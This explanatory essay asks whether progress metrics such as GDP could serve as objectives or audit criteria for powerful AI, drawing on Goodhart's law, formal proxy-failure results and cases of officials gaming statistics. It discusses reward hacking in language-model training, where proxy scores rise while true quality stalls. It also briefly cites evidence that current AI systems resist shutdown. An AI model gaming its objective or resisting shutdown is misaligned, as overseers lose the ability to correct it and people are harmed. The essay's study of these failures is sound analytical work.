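# Measuring civilizational progress as an objective or audit criterion for powerful AI

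## Progress metrics, proxies and objectives

A progress metric is a number, or a set of numbers, that people use to judge whether a society is getting better. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have proposed many, including national output, life expectancy and self-reported life satisfaction, and governments already use some to guide policy. Very capable AI systems raise the further question of whether anyone could safely give such a system one of these metrics as its goal, or use one to check what it has done.

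The best-known progress metric is gross domestic product (GDP). Callen's *Gross Domestic Product* defines it as the monetary value of the final goods and services (those bought by the final user) produced in a country in a given period. GDP counts goods and services produced for sale and some that governments provide, such as defence and education, but not unpaid work or the black market.

Nobody designed GDP to show whether life was improving. In 1932, during the Great Depression, US senator Robert La Follette wanted more federal spending, but the government needed better figures to decide where the money should go. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020), his Senate resolution therefore directed the Commerce Department to estimate national income, the forerunner of GDP. The economist Simon Kuznets ran the work, and his report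 to the Senate in January 1934 warned that the welfare of a nation can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income". The Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP* quotes this warning and adds that, more than ninety years later, governments still watch GDP more closely than any other number.

Kuznets had reasons for not equating national income with welfare. The total left out the work that family members do for one another and illegal trades such as bootlegging. It also did not show how income was distributed, or how hard and unpleasant the work behind it had been. *GDP*, by Policy Research in Macroeconomics, reproduces a passage in which Kuznets complained of people who saw national income fall by 30 per cent and concluded that welfare had fallen by 30 per cent too.

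### Describing, steering and checking

Whether a metric is any good depends on what people do with it, and there are three things they might do.

People can use a progress metric to describe a society, as Kuznets did with national income. His *National Income, 1929-1932* (1934), a summary bulletin, presents national income as an attempt to describe the whole economy "under one aspect", the size of its net product. Even the measure of that one aspect depended on how income was defined. The income the economy produced fell by 53 per cent between 1929 and 1932, but the income individuals received fell by only 40 per cent, because businesses paid out more than they made. After adjusting for falling prices, the purchasing power of the income received fell by perhaps 25 per cent. A reader can compare all three figures and learn from the differences.

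People can also use a metric as an objective, which is the quantity an optimizer is built or told to increase. An optimizer is anything, such as a ministry, a firm or an AI system, that chooses its actions because they raise some quantity. The choice of definition matters much more when the metric is an objective. For example, a government whose only objective was to raise the income individuals receive could order companies to pay wages and dividends out of their reserves, which would raise the figure while the companies went broke.

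The remaining use of a metric is as an audit criterion, a quantity that people use to judge an optimizer's results and that the optimizer gets no reward for increasing. People could immediately expose the government in the last paragraph by checking the figure for income produced, which subtracts business losses, provided that nobody had also told the government to raise that figure.

Critics of economic growth have long made two separate complaints about the national accounts. Moss recalls in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a conference volume on the accounts, that by late 1969 gross national product (a close relative of GDP) was under attack "both as a goal of national effort and as a measuring rod". Critics charged that it mismeasured changes in welfare, and that pursuing it as a goal distorted national priorities and ruined the environment. A better measure would answer the complaint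 about measurement but might do very little about the complaint about goals. In a 1962 remark quoted by the OECD, Kuznets had already asked anyone who set a goal of growth to specify "more growth of what and for what".

### A school and its test scores

A number that describes something well can still be a bad target. Suppose a school's curriculum contains 400 things a pupil should know, and a test asks about 40 of them, picked at random. A pupil who knows 300 of the 400 will get about 30 questions right. The score is a fair guide to learning, and an inspector can rely on it to compare towns or years.

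Then the education ministry ties teachers' pay to the score and keeps the same 40 questions every year. Teachers who drill only those 40 can get perfect marks out of pupils who know a tenth of the curriculum. The test is the same, but its 40 questions no longer represent the other 360, because teachers now have a reason to treat them differently.

Paying for results can go wrong in other ways. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) imagine one teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills and another who simply changes the marks. Changing the marks adds nothing to learning. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that training in test-taking need not leave pupils worse off than if nobody had tried to raise the scores, but the scores become a poorer guide to what pupils know, and pushing further on them brings less and less. Paying for results therefore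 may not always backfire. A ministry might get some extra learning for its money at first, but lose its means of telling when the extra learning stopped.

The ministry could protect itself by drawing 40 fresh questions each year, giving them to a sample of pupils, and paying nobody for the result. If the scores tied to payment rise while the unpaid ones stay flat, something is wrong. This check works until the ministry starts dismissing head teachers over the unpaid scores. Head teachers will then aim at those scores too, and the audit criterion will in effect have become an objective.

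### Proxies under pressure

The test score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of the thing they care about. In Manheim and Garrabrant's notation, *s* is a possible state of the world, *G(s)* is how good that state is by the values of the person in charge, and *M(s)* is the metric's value in that state. The person in charge doesn't know enough to act on *G* directly, so they act on *M* instead, for instance by accepting only states where *M(s)* is at least some threshold *c*.

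Optimization pressure is how strongly an optimizer's choices favour actions that raise a given number. In the model, a higher threshold means more pressure, because fewer states pass. A school that needs half marks to stay open applies a little pressure to raise marks. A school that earns money for every mark applies more, and an AI system that can search millions of ways to raise marks applies more still. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that the damage from optimizing a proxy depends on how much power is used to optimize it, so they consider the problem especially serious for AI.

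Gaming means raising the reported number without improving what it is meant to measure. It includes fraud, like the altered marks, and legal conduct, like drilling the 40 questions. It does not require malice or even awareness. Some proxies also fail under pressure when nobody games them.

Two sayings about proxies come up constantly, usually in versions broader than the originals. One is Goodhart's law, which comes from British monetary policy. In the early 1970s, economists at the Bank of England were estimating equations for how much money people and companies would want to hold. Hacche, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, recounts that a colleague had judged such equations accurate enough about the past to be "a useful guide for monetary policy", then re-examines them in the light of more recent experience. The economist Charles Goodhart was working on the same equations.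 In Goodhart's own account, reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), some decline in such relationships was to be expected, given the oil shock, the jump in inflation and the property boom and bust of those years. But Goodhart found it remarkable that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures of money that the authorities had chosen as targets.

At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart turned this into a law, which he meant as a humorous throwaway line: any statistical regularity that economists have observed "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". There is evidence for it. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, reports a 1985 comparison of developed economies. In each country, the measure of money that policy targeted behaved differently from the country's other measures. An oil shock affects every measure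 of money in a country, so it cannot easily explain why the targeted one differed. People now use "Goodhart's law" more broadly to mean that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once it becomes a target.

Campbell's law comes from the American psychologist Donald Campbell, who worked on the evaluation of social programmes. In the version that Manheim and Garrabrant quote, Campbell wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more subject it becomes to corruption and "the more apt it will be to distort and corrupt the social processes" that it should monitor. The indicator becomes unreliable, much as in Goodhart's law, and the activity it measures also gets worse. In the school example, the scores stop showing what pupils know, and the lessons get worse because the teachers have dropped nine-tenths of the curriculum. The damage to the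 activity is the greater worry for anyone thinking of giving a progress metric to a powerful optimizer, because a government can stop using a corrupted statistic but can't give pupils back the lessons they missed.

### Why the question is live

AI systems already work for long stretches without a person directing each step. Anthropic said that its AI model Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). That November, the heads of the leading AI companies argued in public over how much decision-making people should hand to such systems. Mills (2026), in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent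 AI. Mills also recalled a 2024 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that AI systems might one day distribute economic resources. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI both argued for keeping people in charge. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that he distinguishes an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as designing a cancer drug, from beginning to end. Progress metrics matter on either view, because an AI that distributes resources needs some account of what makes one distribution better than another, and if AI systems only ever complete tasks, somebody still has to check the combined effect of those tasks.

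### Four questions to ask of a metric

Omissions from a progress metric are more dangerous when the metric is an objective than when it is a description, because a reader who knows about them can allow for them. In Callen's example, GDP counts a baker's loaf when a customer buys it but not when the baker makes the same loaf for the family. The Consilience Project's essay on the idea of progress argues that whatever a society leaves out of its measure of progress is often harmed in the pursuit of progress, and gives leaded petrol as a case. In 1921 the chemist Thomas Midgley cured engine knock by adding a lead compound to fuel. Engines ran better and used less fuel, but in 1979 alone American cars put more than 200 million pounds of lead into the air. The case is only an analogy, since Midgley was solving an engineering problem, not maximizing a national statistic. But it shows how harm can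 occur without anyone wanting it when the measure of success leaves something out, in this case lead in children's blood.

An index that combines several goods implies trade-offs between them, meaning how much of one good can be lost for a gain in another without changing the index's value. For example, an index that awards one point for every $1,000 of average yearly income and five points for every year of life expectancy treats a year of life as worth $5,000 of yearly income. A newspaper reader may never notice this trade-off, but an optimizer would act on it, shortening lives by a year wherever doing so raised average yearly income by more than $5,000. One alternative is a dashboard, such as the UN's 2026 indicators, which reports indicators side by side without adding them up. But the IMF's *The search continues for a better gauge of prosperity than GDP alone* (2021) argues that choosing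 between policies that help in different ways requires an index, and that a single number makes it harder for officials to pick whichever statistic flatters them.

One can find a metric's weak points by asking how it could rise without the world improving. For example, if two bakers who each bake for their own families start selling the loaves to each other instead, GDP rises even though they bake no more bread. People have usually found some of the tricks for raising an existing progress metric this way, but an optimizer cleverer than they are may find others, so a list of known tricks is only a minimum.

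The last question is what the world would look like with the metric at its maximum, assuming nobody cheats. GDP can rise because people give up their evenings and weekends to work, or because a country extracts its minerals faster, and Callen lists lost leisure and the depletion of natural resources among the things GDP does not show. The extra output may be worth these losses up to a point. At the maximum, the output would still be real, but everyone who can work would be working every hour they can stand. Statisticians describing a country seldom need to think about this because no country has come near the maximum of such a metric, but an AI system that was good enough at raising it might.

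## How a proxy fails when it is optimized hard

A progress metric can fail in different ways, and a fix for one may not help with another. Better surveys would make life-satisfaction scores more accurate, for instance, but they wouldn't stop an optimizer from sacrificing whatever the scores leave out. Manheim and Garrabrant sort the failures into four types, according to what makes the proxy diverge from the goal.

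### Four types of failure

Suppose a government surveys life satisfaction in 300 towns and copies the policies of the town with the highest score. People there are probably happier than most, but the town was probably also lucky in who answered the survey, because luck helps a town reach the top. Its true satisfaction is therefore likely to be lower than its score. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart. It affects every inexact measure, but it is mild, since the top town is still a better model than a town picked at random.

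Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes the world outside the range in which people saw the proxy working. Where many people are hungry, the food supply per person is a good guide to nutrition, but a planner who raised it to 6,000 calories a day would cause obesity. Manheim and Garrabrant give two reasons the relationship may not hold at such extremes. The people who estimated it may have seen too narrow a range to learn its true shape, just as a short piece of a curve looks straight, or the relationship itself may change beyond some point.

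Causal Goodhart comes from acting on the world to move the proxy. Rich regions are brighter at night than poor ones, so satellite photographs are a fair guide to prosperity. But prosperity causes the light, so an optimizer that covered a desert in floodlights would raise the metric without making anyone richer. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that even people who understand the wind perfectly can spoil their own forecasts by building many windmills in one place, because the windmills slow the wind.

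In adversarial Goodhart, someone with their own goals breaks the link between the proxy and what it is meant to measure. If a government pays towns for every new business, a town can persuade its baker to split one bakery into four companies. In the usual fable, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras and killed them for the reward. An AI system with GDP as its objective would likewise have a reason to look for tricks its designers had missed.

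### Goods that the metric leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens to things people care about that are left out of an AI system's objective. In the model, the state of the world is a list of *L* numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. People's utility *U* and a cost function *C* both rise whenever any attribute rises. Only states with *C* ≤ 0 are possible, which represents limited resources, and each attribute has a lowest possible value. People can't write down everything they care about, so they give the system a proxy that depends on only *J* of the *L* attributes. The system then moves the world step by step through possible states until the proxy is as high as possible.

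If this process settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. Suppose the system had stopped while one of these attributes was still above its minimum. It could reduce that attribute slightly, which would free resources without lowering the proxy, and spend them on an attribute the proxy includes, which would raise the proxy. So the proxy was not yet at its maximum.

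Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content online. It has four attributes (advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community), utility is their sum, and their squares may add up to no more than 100. The same arithmetic can describe a country that cares equally about income, health, leisure and friendship but has an index of only income and health. One possible path looks like this, if no good can fall below zero:

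| | Income | Health | Leisure | Friendship | Index | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Index at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The index rises throughout. True value rises with it at first, reaches the highest level possible for this country, and then falls below where it started. Someone who watched only the first half of the path would conclude that the index was an excellent objective.

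Optimizing a proxy doesn't always end this badly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it eventually drives utility below any given level if two conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or has utility below that level. Second, some good that the proxy omits must be able to fall far enough. The first condition holds under some technical assumptions if returns diminish, meaning that the more people have of a good, the less utility another unit adds relative to the resources it takes.

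Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues against these conditions on two grounds. First, they don't show that true value will fall, because the unnamed goods may reach their minimum before much harm occurs. A country that started with only one unit of each good in the table would have a true value of 4, and maximizing the index would raise it to 14.1. Second, the conditions are too demanding, because they exclude any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, and proxies can surely fail in a world with such a limit.

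Neth proposes a simpler condition, called Actual Balance. It holds when some good that the metric leaves out is above its minimum today, and every possible world with that good at its minimum is worse than today's. Under this condition, a process that settles at the proxy's maximum must end in a world worse than today's. The condition requires only that people can rank states of the world, without putting numbers on them.

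Anyone can also use it to test a progress metric. GDP, for example, leaves out political freedom. Anyone who thinks that no amount of output could make up for having no political freedom should expect a world with maximum GDP to be worse than ours, if the model's other assumptions hold. Neth draws a similar conclusion about policies that aim only at raising GDP.

One of those other assumptions in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is that more of any good always uses up resources. A commenter on the blog post *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objects that this in effect rules out gains that require no trade-off. Real policies often improve several things at once. A vaccination campaign can raise both health and output, and an optimizer of GDP would want workers healthy and rested enough to produce. This is a good reason to expect the early stages of optimization to go better than the model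 implies. It offers less protection in the late stages, because the optimizer would keep people only as healthy as production required, and if machines did the producing, it might not keep them healthy at all.

Neth also concedes that the results concern the long run. They show what eventually happens but not how soon, so a government can't use them to judge whether trouble is two years or two centuries away.

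### Light and heavy tails

A metric that leaves nothing out can still contain errors, and whether they matter depends mostly on how often very large ones occur. Write the score of an option, such as a policy, as *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *G* is its true value and *ξ* is the error. Suppose that, across all the options an optimizer could choose, *G* and *ξ* are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) centred on zero. Then the expected true value of an option with score *m* is

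*m* × Var(*G*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(*ξ*)),

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. With equal variances this comes to *m*/2. An optimizer that finds a policy with a score of 10 should expect a true value of 5, and if it searches harder and finds one with a score of 20, it should expect 10. Half of every score is error, but harder selection still pays.

Normal distributions thin out very fast. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* points out that among values at least four standard deviations above the average, fewer than one in a hundred reaches five. A very high total is therefore most likely to come from a fairly large amount of each part.

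A quantity is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as *x* grows. Personal wealth is an example, since most fortunes are modest but a few are thousands of times larger. When heavy-tailed quantities add up to a very high total, it is most likely because one of them is enormous. If a proxy's error is heavy-tailed and the true value isn't, a very high proxy score almost always comes from an enormous error.

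*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves results about selecting options by a proxy score that equals the true value plus an error. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, selection raises the expected true value at first, but as the required score keeps rising, the expected true value falls back to the average of all options. If the error's tail is lighter than an exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value instead grows without limit.

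El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analysed the cases in between. They assumed that true value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the proxy's errors follow an exponential distribution, the average true value of the selected options rises as selection gets stricter and then levels off, which they call weak Goodhart. If the errors follow a heavy-tailed power law, it rises and then falls back towards one half, the average from picking at random. They use the term strong Goodhart for cases like this, where further optimization does harm.

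Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a benign regime, in which true value keeps rising even though the correlation between score and true value among the top options falls to zero. With normal distributions, the result is benign if true value varies more than the error does. An auditor who looked only at the top-scoring policies would find that their scores no longer predicted their true value, and might wrongly conclude that selecting on the metric had been useless. Majka and El-Mhamdi use "strong" more narrowly, for cases in which true value falls to its minimum.

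Optimizing a metric can do harm even when selection is weak. For power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough rule that, if the metric and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting more narrowly than the top 49 per cent of options may be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is about 14 per cent, and safely selecting the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995. Few social statistics correlate with anything at 0.99, and an AI system that picked the best of a million policies would be selecting the top 0.0001 per cent. Where true value is itself heavy-tailed, harm starts only under much stronger selection.

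The error in a progress metric such as GDP could be heavy-tailed. Suppose two bakers invent a new kind of loaf and each sells one to the other for a million dollars. Statisticians have no earlier price to compare, so GDP might rise by two million dollars because of a few dollars' worth of bread. Nothing in the definition of GDP limits the size of such an error. Past accuracy doesn't rule it out, because the distribution that matters covers everything the optimizer could do. Even if statisticians had revised a country's GDP by less than 1 per cent every year for decades, that record would not be evidence about transactions that nobody had yet had a reason to invent.

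A score with a ceiling, such as life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, can still be badly wrong. The error is the gap between the score and the true value, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang observe that this gap can be huge if the true value can be hugely negative. For example, a society could score 9 out of 10 even though its true value is catastrophically low.

### How bad is no gain at all?

Kwa and colleagues use the word "catastrophic" for an outcome no better than the average of the unselected options. A commenter on the original blog post objected that this isn't very bad, since it is where everyone started. A co-author replied that how bad it is depends on the options. For a very capable AI system, the average option might be an irreversible jump to a random state of the world.

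*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable AI system that pursues a fixed objective about outcomes provably causes catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. Random actions mostly leave the world as it was, but a competent system can bring about an extreme state.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines how bad such a failure could be using two reference points. Baseline value is what people get if nobody deploys the system. Orthogonal value is what they get from a course of events unrelated to human preferences, and it is typically far worse, because past human work has already shaped the world to suit people. The paper's first example is an AI system whose goal is to accelerate progress, and catastrophic performance means that it undoes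 the benefits of earlier human activity. For a progress metric, then, losing the gain from selection might also mean losing much of what people already had, including drained marshes, clean water and working courts.

### Errors that depend on the truth

Most of the results about tails assume that the error is independent of the true value, and critics of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* criticize this assumption most. One critic's example is that smiling faces are ordinarily a sign of happy people, but would not be in a world with more artificial faces than real ones. Making artificial smiling faces would raise the score and also make it meaningless, so the error isn't just random noise that happened to be large.

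If a metric's errors depend on true value, optimizing it can fail even when the errors are light-tailed. The blog post includes a case in which the metric is perfectly accurate for very good and very bad options and has normally distributed errors only for ordinary ones. The highest scores then come almost entirely from ordinary options with large errors, and the true value of the selected options stops rising. Greater accuracy at the top makes the metric a worse objective, because excellent options no longer benefit from chance overestimates as ordinary ones do.

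Optimizing a metric can even make the expected true value fall without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where this happens although the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value. In their case, extreme errors are most likely where the true value is worst, so very high scores come mostly from terrible options.

Their simulation of a recommender system shows how such dependence could arise. The user's tastes drift towards whatever the system has already shown, but the metric is calculated as if tastes were much harder to shift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the metric and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The algorithm that scored highest on the metric, with 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal. The highest score any algorithm achieved on the goal was 56,539. This is a toy model with invented numbers, but an AI system in charge of public policy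 would also change the people whose well-being it was supposed to raise. Testing it on data about their past behaviour could therefore miss the same kind of failure.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, conclude that nobody can locate in advance the point at which a proxy will fail. Knowing which regime applies requires knowing the tail of the error, and that requires writing down the true goal, which people can't do. They add that a trained system doesn't perfectly pursue even the objective its developers chose, because data and models are limited and training is incomplete. They regard the strong regime as a plausible default for general-purpose AI and call for a limit on how hard anyone optimizes such systems.

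Their point about the breaking point is more convincing than the pessimistic default. The theorems cover particular families of distributions, and not knowing a tail's shape is not evidence that it is heavy. Maier and colleagues give a separate reason for pessimism, that errors can grow in every direction the proxy leaves unconstrained, but this is closer to the argument about omitted goods than to one about tails. The case for a limit still holds, because it requires only that the strong regime is possible and that the damage might be permanent.

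### Over-optimization in language models

The best measurements of these effects come from training chatbots. Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a reward model to predict these preferences, and train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy for what people want.

In 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how this proxy fails. They replaced the human judges with a fixed "gold" reward model, so that they could compute the true score at any moment, and trained proxy models on its preference labels. As they optimized the chatbot against a proxy, the gold score first rose, roughly with the square root of how far the chatbot had moved from its starting point, and then stalled or declined. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this happens both when developers train the chatbot on the proxy and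 when they generate many answers and keep the one the proxy scores highest. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), it also happens in newer methods that train directly on people's preferences.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much human judgement it takes to postpone the decline. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to produce between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of answers, and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. For each of 128 new prompts, the proxy chose the answer it scored highest from up to 8,192 candidates, and the gold model scored that answer.

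The best gold score a proxy could reach grew only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and this pattern held even when about a third of the preferences were wrong. At that rate, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from 600 to about 130 billion. Aouad and colleagues also prove, in a simplified model, that the gain can't exceed a constant times √min(*K*, log *M*), where *K* measures optimization pressure and *M* is roughly the number of comparisons. Once *K* passes log *M*, more pressure brings no further gain and risks lowering the true score.

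If anything like this holds for progress metrics, it is a problem for anyone who wants to optimize them hard. The comparisons would be people's judgements about which of two societies is better off. More computing power can increase optimization pressure very quickly, but people can make only a limited number of careful judgements, and each additional one would help less than the one before.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a case in which optimizing the proxy did not help even early in training. The proxy rewarded surface features of a legal reasoning model's answers, and training shifted all of those features as intended. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy score rose from -0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the proxy score averaged 1.02 and the true reward averaged 0.03. The developers could not have detected this failure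 from the proxy score alone.

Heavy-tailed errors probably don't explain most of this. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, partly by scoring 30,000 random strings of text, and found results consistent with light tails. If errors were both light-tailed and independent of quality, the gold score in the earlier experiments should have kept rising. Those experiments used different reward models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the errors depend on the quality of the answers, or that optimization produces answers unlike any the proxy learned from. A progress metric could fail in the same way even if none of its errors were extreme.

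### When a proxy survives pressure

Some proxies hold up under hard optimization. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if true value has a heavier tail than the error, the correlation between metric and goal among the top options approaches 1, so harder selection makes the metric a better guide. Some choices in public health may fit this case. Eradicating smallpox saved so many lives that no plausible counting error could have made it a bad choice. An optimizer that picks among projects on this scale can do well with a crude metric, provided that the metric isn't enormously wrong about any of its options.

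A proxy also keeps working if the optimizer can't change the goods the proxy leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that when those goods stay fixed, every gain in a well-chosen proxy is a gain in utility. In the table's example, an optimizer that had to leave leisure and friendship at 6 each could raise income and health only to about 3.7 each, and true value would rise from 16 to about 19.5 and stay there. But in practice it is hard to hold a good steady without measuring it, and Neth points out that people leave goods out of a metric largely because they can't measure them.

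People could also change the proxy as they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an optimizer improves the world, at least for a while, if the proxy includes the goods that currently matter most relative to the resources they require. The optimizer must not waste resources, and it must change the world slowly enough for people to revise the proxy in time. If the goods left out of the proxy also stay fixed at each step, and the proxy always pairs the goods that matter most with those that matter least, the process leads to the best possible state. Neth objects that this requires people to measure every good and its importance, and that anyone who could do so would hardly need a proxy. Neth thinks using several proxies at once also helps, but they may all miss the same thing.

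Neth suggests a less demanding approach, in which people build the best proxy they can, run the optimizer, and stop it when things start getting worse, even if they can't say by how much. Then they look for a better proxy and repeat the process. This doesn't guarantee the best outcome, or even an improvement, but it fits the curves that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured, where most of the gain came early in the optimization. It also fits the finding by Marklund and colleagues that limiting an AI system's capabilities by the right amount can produce valuable outcomes as well as prevent catastrophe.

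The plan depends on people noticing the decline and on the optimizer letting them shut it down. Neth cites some evidence that current AI systems resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. Noticing the decline may be harder. Things can get worse for unrelated reasons, such as a drought, and the optimizer's own damage can take years to appear. Farmers may not see that soil is exhausted until long after the record harvests that exhausted it. A fast optimizer could similarly go far past the point where it starts doing harm before anyone sees the damage.

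## What happened when officials were rewarded for development statistics

Governments and aid agencies have rewarded people based on statistics for decades, so there is a long record of what optimizers with human abilities do to progress metrics. Some officials made figures up, and others improved a figure and not much else. But in one large experiment in India, teachers who earned bonuses for two subjects also got better at teaching two subjects that carried no bonus.

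### Paying for one task out of two

A reward can do harm even if everybody is honest. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why employers so seldom pay by results, even when they can measure results well. They answered that most jobs involve several tasks, and a bonus for one of them changes how workers divide their time. One of their examples was a dispute over paying American teachers according to test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and good writing to drill the basic skills on the test.

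In a simple version of the model, a worker has two tasks, and the employer can measure only one. The worker is happy to do a certain amount of work for a flat salary and doesn't care how it is divided between the tasks, so the worker will divide it however the employer asks. But if the employer pays a bonus for the measured task, every hour spent on the other task costs the worker money, so the worker drops the unmeasured task.

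Suppose a nurse is content to work eight hours a day, and the clinic asks her to spend four hours vaccinating, at ten children an hour, and four hours treating sick children. Both tasks are essential, so we can measure the clinic's value by multiplying the hours spent on each, which gives 4 × 4 = 16. The health ministry then introduces a bonus for every vaccination, and the nurse starts working ten hours a day, all of them vaccinating. Vaccinations rise from 40 a day to 100, but the clinic's value falls to 10 × 0 = 0.

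Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when the unmeasured task is essential in this way, the best contract pays a flat wage and no bonus. The proof depends on that assumption. If the clinic's value were the total number of hours worked, the bonus would have raised it from 8 to 10.

The result also depends on the two tasks competing for the worker's effort. In a more general version of the model, doing one task can make the other easier. If the worker does some of both and doesn't mind risk, the best bonus for each unit of the measured task is

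*B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂.

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. *C*₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it, and *C*₁₂ is how much harder it gets as the worker does more of the measured task. Suppose *B*₁ and *B*₂ are both 10 and *C*₂₂ is 2. If the tasks compete, with *C*₁₂ = 1, the best bonus is 5, half of *B*₁. If they help each other, with *C*₁₂ = −1, the best bonus is 15, because it also increases effort on the unmeasured task. If the tasks compete strongly enough, the best bonus is negative, and the employer should in principle fine workers for doing the measured task.

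Workers can also tamper with the measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a geography teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a statewide test. They treat tampering mainly as a waste of effort that employers should weigh when they set a bonus. Tampering has been a much bigger problem than that in the history of development statistics.

### Growth and promotion in China

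China's economy grew by an average of 9.5 per cent a year between 1979 and 2019. Many economists explained this partly by a tournament among officials, in which the Communist Party promoted the local leaders whose economies grew fastest. *Political turnover and economic performance* (Li and Zhou, 2005), which provides the best-known evidence, studied the careers of top provincial leaders from 1979 to 1995 and found that those with better economic performance were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. If the tournament was real, it was probably the largest attempt ever to reward officials for a progress metric, and it coincided with one of the fastest reductions in poverty in history.

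Later researchers have had trouble finding evidence that officials were promoted for economic growth. Su and Tao, in *Meritocracy or Patronage?*, report that when Tao and other colleagues corrected errors in Li and Zhou's data in 2010, the effect of growth on promotion disappeared. Su and Tao then followed all provincial party secretaries and governors from 1978 to 2020. They measured each province's growth relative to the national rate, so that leaders would not get credit for a national boom, and compared each leader with the same leader at other times, to rule out fixed traits such as talent. They found that faster growth did not improve a leader's chances of promotion in any period, but having worked with Deng Xiaoping, Jiang Zemin, Hu Jintao or Xi Jinping did.

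If the party promoted people who were consistently good at producing growth, comparing leaders only with themselves could miss it, and Su and Tao acknowledge that this method tests a somewhat different version of the theory. But other methods also cast doubt on the tournament. In *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China* (2021), the economist Michael Wiebe reports finding no correlation between growth and promotion among the leaders of prefectures, the level below provinces. Wiebe then reanalysed the main papers that had found one, and concluded that their results came from data errors or disappeared under reasonable changes to the statistical model. The evidence for a tournament is better among leaders of counties, the level below prefectures.

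Local governments inflated their figures, whatever the party really rewarded. China's national accounts depend on data that local governments collect, and these governments gain from meeting targets for growth and investment, as Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts*. The National Bureau of Statistics knows that they exaggerate but cannot control them, so it adjusts their numbers downwards. According to NBER's *Official Statistics Overstate China's Growth Rate*, the sum of local GDP figures exceeded national GDP by 5 or 6 per cent between 2003 and 2016. On the production side, the entire gap was in industrial output.

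Chen and colleagues rebuilt the accounts from indicators that local governments were less likely to manipulate. They found that the bureau's corrections were about right until 2008 but too small afterward. They estimate that China's annual growth between 2008 and 2016 was 1.7 percentage points lower than the official figure, which is a large error, though the economy still grew quickly.

Disciplinary investigators found that Min Wang, party secretary of Liaoning province from 2009 to 2015, had been involved in falsifying economic statistics. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) used this case to test a statistical measure of GDP manipulation. The measure rose by an average of about 2.5 percentage points in Liaoning after 2010, and by about 1.2 points in the city of Zhenjiang during another documented case of falsification. These results show that the measure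 responds to known fraud, but two cases are too few to show that it works everywhere.

Inflated figures may help explain why researchers can't find evidence of the promotion tournament. Su and Tao argue that officials can manipulate local statistics so easily that the figures are practically useless for judging their performance. A party leader who knew this would have good reason to promote people on other grounds. Local officials might still exaggerate, since none of them would want to be the only one to report a bad year.

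### Checking dictators' figures from space

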